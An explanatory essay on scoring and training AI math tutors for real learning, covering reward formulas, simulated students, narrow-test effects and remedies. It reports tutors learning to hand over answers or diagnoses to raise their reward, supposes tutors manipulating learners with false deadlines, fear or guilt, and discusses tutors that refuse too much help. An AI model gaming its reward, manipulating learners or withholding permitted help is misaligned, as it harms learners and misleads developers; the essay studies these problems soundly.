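A learning goal needs a score that rises when the student can do more. Several research groups have built such scores for mathematics tutors, and the scores differ mainly in what the student has to do.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, score each possible reply by what the student is likely to write next:

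score = λ × predicted chance of a correct next response + (1 − λ) × rubric score

A student model makes the prediction from the conversation so far. Given one correct and one incorrect response, it ranks the correct one higher about 76% of the time. GPT-4o scores the reply on a rubric with criteria such as accuracy and encouragement. The weight λ (lambda) balances the prediction against the rubric score, and the researchers normally set it to 0.5.

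In one of their examples, a woman buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen, and the student has mixed up the two quantities. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen for the student. Its reply gets a predicted chance of 0.59 and full marks on the rubric, for a score of 0.795. The trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is, and its reply gets 0.84 and full marks, for a score of 0.92. In training, the researchers pair replies whose scores differ by more than 0.1 and adjust the model towards the higher-scoring one.

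The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted chance of 0.65 of getting a correct response from the student, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.45 for human tutors'. Its rubric score almost matched GPT-4o's. Two volunteers also ranked its replies as the most likely to get a correct response, but their rankings hardly agreed.

A student's correct response immediately after a tutor's message is assisted performance. Scarlatos and colleagues found that their tutor got more of these responses mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. That can be good teaching for a student who is stuck, but a student who divides 50 by 2 when asked has not shown that she would have thought to do it herself.

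Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues wait until the end of the conversation and then test the student on the problem they have been discussing:

reward = share of the student's answers that are correct − λ × penalty

Another language model makes several judgments of the tutor. The penalty is 1 if any of them is that the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the student is always right after being told the answer, and right 40% of the time after guidance that isn't penalised. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.5, telling earns 0.5 and guidance earns 0.4, so training favours telling. If λ is 0.75, telling earns 0.25, so training favours guidance.

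Their results show the same trade-off.

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
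| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The gains in the middle column don't show independence, because the student answers with the whole conversation still in view and can copy any solution the tutor has given. For the same reason, LearnLM's small gain is poor evidence that it teaches badly.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test, and their reward comes closest to the independence test. After a conversation about one problem, the simulated student attempts a new one that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The program hides everything the tutor wrote and leaves only the student's own messages. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

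gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25. If the success rate falls, the score is the size of the fall. A tutor that says something false or hands over the solution gets a fixed penalty instead.

Hiding the tutor's words was not enough to stop it from giving answers. Without the penalties, the smallest model gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the researchers included them. The simulated student's gain was almost the same in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25. Without the penalties, giving the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward but didn't lower it either, so training did not remove the behavior. This comparison uses only one training run per version.

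Training the largest model raised its gain from 0.22 to 0.29 and changed how it taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of its teaching moves to 21.8%, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. It also stopped setting independent work. Macina and colleagues explain that each training conversation covers one problem, so any benefit from leaving the student to work alone comes too late for the test. Training therefore removed fading, even though the reward was based on testing the student without the tutor.

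### Why the students are simulated

All three groups used language models as students, mostly because training needs far more conversations than people could provide. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used 10,000 training problems with eight conversations each, so one pass through them takes 80,000 conversations. The eight conversations about a problem should also start from the same point, but a child would remember the problem from the first one. Records of real students are also sparse. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of English learners' writing in which the typical learner contributed three essays.

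But a simulated student of this kind cannot become reliant on its tutor. Its model stays fixed throughout training, and it starts each conversation with no memory of the last. It does not forget the method, get tired, or gradually stop trying because help has always come quickly. Training therefore does not penalize a tutor that would produce these effects in a pupil over a term. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student lacks human working memory, emotions and childhood misconceptions.

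Simulated students also tend to make the tutor look better than it is. Adak and colleagues list hazards such as feigned confusion, simulated students that know more than they should, and judges that share the simulator's preferences. Teachers who have looked at simulated students find them unrealistically attentive.

Yang and colleagues try to make the simulation more realistic by training it on real learners' records. They first train one model on many students in a subject, then adapt a copy to each individual. In chess, their simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating that player. Human experts rated a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators as more accurate and more personal than one trained against GPT-5.4. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure whether anyone's chess improved.

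The simulators also had to respond to guidance. Yang and colleagues measure this by whether the simulated student moves to the right answer after reading the tutor's advice, and their chess simulators scored 0.91. The advice always pointed to the right answer, so a simulator could score well by doing whatever the tutor recommended, even though it would then score zero on discrimination between right and wrong advice.

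### Trained tutors and instructed tutors

Few studies of language-model tutors have tested what people learn. Of the 88 papers that Adak and colleagues examined, 15 trained a tutor or otherwise optimised its teaching, 10 measured human learning, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. When a company cites a classroom result for a tutor "trained to teach", the trial may therefore have tested a different system.

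The Taipei trial, for example, is good evidence for optimising towards learning, since the students took a supervised exam months after they started. But the researchers optimised only the choice of the next problem. The system estimated each student's mastery from her serious attempts and her conversations with the chatbot, simulated possible sequences of problems, and picked the next problem's difficulty from four levels. Both groups used the chatbot, which only had instructions to hold back answers until students had made a real effort.

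OpenAI's trial of study mode likewise tested a set of instructions, not a model trained on learning outcomes. LearnLM's developers did train it further, on a mix of generated and human-collected teaching data, but they did not reward it for improving real pupils' unassisted performance.

| System | What made it teach | What its developers optimised | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode at launch | Instructions | No learning score in training | Trial with college students |
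| Taipei chatbot | Instructions | No learning score in training | Both groups had it |
| Taipei problem selection | Planning algorithm | Estimated mastery | Unassisted exam |
| LearnLM | Further training | Fit to teaching data | Eedi trial, with tutors checking |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Further training | Predicted next response and rubric | Two volunteers rated replies |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Further training | Simulated answers to the same problem | None |
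| Macina and colleagues | Further training | Simulated answers to a new problem | None |

A general model with good instructions can score higher than a model trained to tutor. Macina and colleagues compared their largest tutoring model with general models on a benchmark of simulated tutoring conversations, where another language model scored each tutor from 0 to 1 for avoiding too much help. With plain instructions, the trained tutor scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67. When the instructions included the marking criteria, Claude scored 0.97 and the trained tutor scored 0.86. Claude's higher score partly reflects how well it follows a rubric, but a school can also write down what it wants from a tutor.

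Pupils may be able to switch off the instructions given to a tutor, or keep pushing until the tutor stops following them, as students did in the proofs course. A trained habit might hold up better, but a developer has to test that with pupils who keep pressing for the answer. A school that hears a tutor was "trained for learning" should ask what the company scored and whether the scores came from real or simulated students.

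## Checking whether a tutor trained for test scores still builds reliance

Training a tutor for learning outcomes favours learner independence only to the extent that the outcomes measure independence. A tutor trained to raise scores on a fractions exam will tend to produce learners who do well on that exam. They may or may not be able to start the next topic alone, because the training didn't reward that ability.

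In this invented example, four similar groups of learners take the same course for a term. One group has no tutor, and the other three each have a different one. Tutor A gives answers on request. Tutor B explains the first problems in full and then fades its help. Tutor C plans all its learners' study, checks every answer and drills them on questions like those on the exam. At the end, everyone takes the course exam without help. They then spend an hour alone with a textbook chapter on a new topic and answer questions about it.

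| | Score with tutor | Course exam, alone | New topic, studied alone | Sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | – | 65 | 50 | – |
| Tutor A (gives answers) | 90 | 55 | 42 | 6 |
| Tutor B (fades its help) | 80 | 75 | 60 | 2 |
| Tutor C (plans and drills) | 85 | 80 | 45 | 5 |

A company will choose A if it selects for usage or assisted scores, C if it selects for exam results, and B only if it selects for the new-topic score.

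Tutor C's D is +15 on the exam, the best of the three, but −5 on the new topic, so its learners are less able to learn alone than if they had never had a tutor. They know more of the course than the other tutors' learners, and a parent is right to be pleased with their exam results. But for a whole term they never had to decide what to study next or whether an answer was correct. C has built reliance, but it need not have manipulated anyone, since it may have told learners openly that it would handle the planning.

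A school that cares only about this year's exam has a reason to prefer C, because choosing B means giving up 5 points on the exam to gain 15 on the new topic.

### Scores taken with help available

The most basic mistake is to reward the tutor for what learners achieve while it is helping them. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor that guides groups of students towards a medical diagnosis. In early experiments, when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon.

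Hints can cause a milder version of the same problem. In the proofs course, AI support raised homework scores without a detectable gain on the exam. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* cites a similar result from a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues, who compared a hint-based tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT and no AI during a 90-minute exercise. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge or understood code significantly better than the group without AI. A company that trained its tutor to raise exercise scores would have counted both kinds of AI as successes.

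Reliance shows up as assisted scores that rise from one version of the tutor to the next while unassisted scores stay flat or fall. A gap between the two scores is not enough evidence, because a good tutor also produces one. The developer can check for reliance with a short test that learners take without the tutor and that is not used in training.

### Teaching to a narrow test

Taking the tutor away before the test rules out tutor A but not tutor C. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward for one measurable task draws effort away from others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing, because the tests covered only basic skills.

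In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides her attention among several tasks. With two tasks, the pay is:

pay = fixed wage + a × measured result of task 1 + b × measured result of task 2

The worker divides her attention to maximize her expected pay minus the cost of her effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that this cost depends only on her total attention, so the tasks compete. Raising *a* then moves attention towards task 1. If the employer cannot measure task 2, *b* has to be zero, and a strong reward for task 1 can leave task 2 with almost no attention. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure task 1 accurately. More generally, rewarding an activity is less desirable when the activities that compete with it are harder to measure.

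A learner's time with an AI tutor is limited. Suppose ten minutes a week of drilling adds 3 points to her exam score, while the same time spent planning her own revision adds 1 point to her exam score and 4 to her new-topic score. A tutor trained on exam scores will move towards spending all her time on drilling. Making the reward larger won't help, because drilling will still be rewarded three times as much as planning.

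The advice about fixed wages doesn't apply directly to AI, because a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, whereas training cannot change a model that receives no score. The nearest equivalent is to give a general model good instructions and not train it on test scores at all. Another difference, according to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, is that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. A developer can read the reward formula and list the abilities it leaves out, and a school can ask to see that list.

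Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, looked for this trade-off among human teachers, using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigned students to professors for introductory calculus. The professors all used the same syllabus and exams, and each marked one exam question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour her own class. Students then had to take courses that built on calculus, such as Calculus II and aeronautics, again with randomly assigned professors. This let Carrell and West estimate how much each calculus professor affected results in calculus and in the later courses.

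The effects were small. Students whose professor was one standard deviation better at raising calculus scores scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in calculus, or roughly 0.6% of the points in the course. Calculus professors affected results in later courses by about as much, but those who ranked higher on one effect tended to rank lower on the other. Carrell and West found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in students' evaluations. Students of professors with more than three years' experience tended to score lower in calculus and higher in later courses.

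The correlation of −0.68 overstates the evidence for a trade-off, because it comes from ranking noisy estimates for individual professors. The variances and covariance in Carrell and West's statistical model imply a correlation of about −0.15, and the data are compatible with either a positive or a negative relationship. In an earlier version, Carrell and West wrote that students whose professors did well in the first course did "significantly worse" in later ones, but the covariance in the 2010 draft is not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that how much professors raised scores in the current term was a poor guide to whether they helped their students later.

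The cause is also unclear, and Carrell and West say they can only speculate about it. The professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it, while more experienced colleagues covered the subject more broadly. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

Two later studies are more favourable to exam scores. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) used 20 years of records from the US Naval Academy, where first-year students also cannot choose their instructors. They separated scores on the common final exam, which a committee marks in several subjects, from course grades, which the instructor partly controls. Instructors who raised common exam scores also raised their students' grades in the next course, while those who gave generous course grades lowered their students' later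 grades. They suggest that easy grades mislead students about how hard a subject is and how much work it needs.

The other study, by De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange, covered 339,844 students at the University of Phoenix. According to Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* (2017), a strong classroom instructor, at the 87th percentile, raised test scores by 0.49 standard deviations in a first mathematics course and by 0.48 in the second. An online instructor at the same percentile raised them by 0.14 and 0.05. Nearly all of the classroom benefit lasted into the second course, but only about a third of the online benefit did.

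An exam can therefore be a reasonable guide to later learning, so a developer can sensibly train on a good one. But these studies compared ordinary teachers. Training searches through thousands of variations in a tutor's behaviour for whatever raises the score, so it is more likely than a teacher to find habits that raise the score without improving learning. People under pressure find such habits too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to statewide test questions to get a better performance rating.

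Teaching to a narrow test shows up as a gain that shrinks when the questions change or the next course begins. Carrell and West cite Barlevy and Neal's proposal to tie teachers' pay to tests with entirely new questions each time, which removes the incentive to coach pupils on old ones. Such tests would stop a tutor from drilling answers, but tutor C could still drill the types of question that the exam always contains.

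### Planning, checking and short horizons

Tutor C would still be a problem if its exam were excellent, because a learner can master a course without ever planning her own work, and an exam score will not show this. A school can test planning by having learners choose their own exercises for a week, with the tutor answering only when they ask. A learner who can still plan will spend more of that week on the topics she gets wrong. To test whether she can check her own work, the school can ask her to mark her answers before the tutor does and count the mistakes she misses.

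Human teachers may affect these abilities too. Insler and colleagues think lenient instructors damage skills including dividing up study time, learning with little guidance, and telling hard subjects from easy ones. They inferred this from grades and did not test the skills directly.

OpenAI also intends to improve its models using its measurement suite, which tracks how learners plan their studying. That would address part of tutor C's failure. But a tutor trained to increase planning in conversations could easily do so by opening every session with a request for a plan, and the learner could type "fractions, then ratios" without having thought about it. Someone has to watch her study without the tutor to find out whether she plans when nobody asks.

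Measuring too soon is a problem for any outcome, including a new-topic score, because the benefits of good teaching often fade. Carrell and West cite one study of schoolteachers in which 20% of the effect on test scores remained a year later, and another in which about half remained after one year and none after two in mathematics. At those rates, a 10-point gain in June would be worth 2 to 5 points the following June. Any comparison made in the first June will favor a tutor that is better at producing short-lived gains.

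A short horizon can also penalise help whose benefit comes late, such as leaving a learner to work through a hard problem alone. If two tutors swap ranks when the same learners take a later test, that is a sign the horizon was too short.

### Fear, flattery and false claims

A training goal based only on scores does not penalise a tutor for how it raises them. If a learner practises harder because the tutor has lied about her exam date, her score rises, and training makes the lie more likely even if nobody intended this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. The paper draws such incentives as paths in a diagram. Here the path would run from the tutor's message to the learner's fear, then to her extra practice, her exam score and the tutor's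 reward.

Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system may never act on a training incentive, for example because it had too little training or data. They still expect such incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn.

Training a tutor on later test scores would probably discourage it from flattering students more than from frightening them. The Naval Academy results suggest that students who receive undeserved high grades do worse in the next course, and a tutor that praises weak work may lower later scores in the same way. Fear, however, could keep students doing extra practice all year. False claims about deadlines or how far ahead the rest of the class is could therefore raise scores, although false claims about fractions would usually lower them.

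These means do not show up as failures in the results, so the examiner has to look for them in transcripts. They are evidence of manipulation rather than reliance.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most useful remedy is a delayed, unassisted test that includes new material. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) sets out an "informativeness principle" for deciding what a worker's pay should depend on. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did that the existing signal lacks. If valuable information arrives late, pay should depend on it. Holmström's example is executives in the 1990s who could sell their stock options too soon, before anyone knew how their decisions had turned out.

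The new-topic score meets this condition, because the exam score alone cannot show whether a tutor drilled its learners or taught them to study. But adding the new-topic score to the reward does not necessarily change which tutor wins. Suppose the developer uses:

reward = exam score + w × new-topic score

With w = 0.2, tutor C earns 89 and tutor B earns 87. B earns more only if w is above one third. A company could truthfully say that it rewards independent learning while giving it too little weight to change which tutor earns more.

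Delayed tests are hard to use for training. A company might get one new-topic score per learner each term, while training needs thousands of scored conversations. A learner's other lessons also affect her score, and someone has to keep writing new questions. A practical compromise is to train on quick unassisted tests and use the delayed ones to choose between finished versions of the tutor.

Optimising over a longer period can also give a system more opportunities to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot get someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. Likewise, a tutor rewarded for test scores in June has all year to make a learner anxious about letting it down. Tutors optimised over longer periods therefore need closer monitoring of how they get their results.

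Putting a price on help is cheaper, because the developer can calculate it from the logs. The reward might be:

reward = exam score − price × percentage of steps that the tutor supplied

Suppose tutor B supplies 30% of the steps, tutor C supplies 40%, and a fourth tutor, which refuses almost every request, supplies 5%. The fourth tutor's learners waste time arguing with it, so they score 60 on the exam, 5 points below learners with no tutor.

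| Price per percentage point | Tutor B | Tutor C | Refusing tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 63 | 64 | 58 |
| 0.55 | 58.5 | 58 | 57.25 |
| 0.70 | 54 | 52 | 56.5 |

The penalty selects B only if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, a range a developer would not know in advance. A lower penalty selects C, and a higher one selects the tutor that refuses to help. The penalty also applies only to steps in a solution, so C could keep choosing every exercise without being penalized.

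With planned fading, the designers decide how help will decrease instead of leaving it to training. A tutor might give worked examples in the first two weeks, hints in the next four, and only a check of the final answer after that. In the last weeks the learner could also choose her own exercises, which would give her the practice in planning that tutor C takes away. However, a fixed schedule doesn't account for whether a learner is ready. Tying each reduction to her success is fairer, for example by withdrawing hints after she has solved three similar problems alone and restoring them if she gets stuck. But she can then get the hints back by failing on purpose. Trials of AI tutors have mostly compared having a tutor with not having one, or one style of help with another, so they provide little guidance on how quickly help should fade.

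None of these remedies deals with a false deadline, which requires separate limits on the means a tutor may use. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason for such limits when they argue that constraints can substitute for rewards where performance is hard to measure. In their example, a firm should restrict employees' personal business most tightly where it has trouble measuring the work it wants from them.

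Some developers already impose such limits. Macina and colleagues penalise a conversation if the tutor makes a false claim, gives a full solution, wrongly corrects the student, confirms a student's mistake or reduces the remaining work to something trivial. After finding that its tutor gave away diagnoses, *ClinTutor-R1* scored the teaching process separately from the outcome and added a safety veto, so that a high score for teaching style could not offset a factual error.

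A veto is better than a points penalty for serious faults. If lying about the exam date adds 8 points to a learner's score and the penalty is 5, lying still raises the tutor's reward by 3. But a veto works only for faults that someone has listed and that the judge, usually another language model, can detect. A guilt trip doesn't have to contain a false claim, so it could pass all of Macina and colleagues' checks. Filtering out bad conversations also led to subtler manipulation in some of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, so people would still need to read transcripts.

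A school can also limit what it asks the tutor to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong reward for the first does not take attention from the second. The tutor could provide practice and feedback on fractions while the teacher and pupils decide what to study. This takes some of the teacher's time, but it is probably the simplest protection against tutor C, and it does not depend on how the company trained its product.

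### Withholding too much help

Developers and schools that worry about reliance can overcorrect by rewarding a tutor for refusing to help. Koedinger and Aleven, who described the assistance dilemma, warned that too little help can leave a student stuck.

Penalizing a tutor for giving help would probably hurt less confident students most. In the proofs course, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* measured confidence on a seven-point scale. Among students with the same midterm score, a student one point more confident was predicted to send the chatbot 39% fewer messages and make 31% fewer requests for feedback. The penalty would therefore be largest in conversations with less confident students, and training could teach the tutor to help them less.

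A tutor can ask questions without giving useful help. One student in the course was counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. She chose the two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then their suits. This leaves out hands in which the other cards include a pair, such as two kings, so her method finds only 84,480 of the 103,776 hands. The chatbot asked how her approach might create duplicates or omissions. When she said she was not sure, it wrongly told her that the method might count some hands more than once. The exchange had the usual signs of good tutoring, an attempt by the student and a question from the tutor, but the tutor sent her looking for a mistake she had not made. It would have helped her much more to ask whether her method included a hand with two kings, or to tell her that it did not.

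A tutor that withholds too much help can still seem effective if struggling learners stop using it. Suppose that 60 strong learners average 80 on a test and 40 struggling learners average 40, so the overall average is 64. If half of the struggling learners give up and miss the test, the average rises to 70, even though nobody has learned anything. The school can avoid this error by counting everyone who was given the tutor, including those who left. It should also look separately at learners who started behind, and at how often learners close the tutor right after it refuses a request.

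Some evidence seems to favour demanding teachers. Insler and colleagues added students' ratings from a public website and found that students of instructors rated as difficult did better in the next course, and that difficulty mattered about four times as much as overall rating. The instructors whose students did best later were rated both difficult and poor overall. But these students could not drop the course or switch instructors, so the extra difficulty may have made them work harder, whereas someone using an AI tutor at home can close it and ask another chatbot for the answer. Demanding instructors are also not necessarily unhelpful, since they may explain the hard problems they set very well.

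### When a learning goal does favour independence

A learning goal favours independence when the easiest way for a tutor to raise the score is to make learners more able to work alone. Learners have to take the test without help, on questions the tutor could not have drilled. Part of the test should cover a topic they have studied by themselves, and that part needs enough weight to change which tutor scores highest. At least some of the tests should take place months later, and the results should include learners who stopped using the tutor. A version of the tutor that breaks the limits on teaching methods should be disqualified, however high its scores are.

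Few developers will meet all of these conditions, and a developer that meets only some can still make a good product. If it trained its tutor to raise scores on an unassisted course exam, it can claim that the tutor raises those scores, but it has no basis for claiming that the tutor makes learners more independent. A school that wants to know whether learners become more independent can run its own new-topic test on pupils with and without the tutor.
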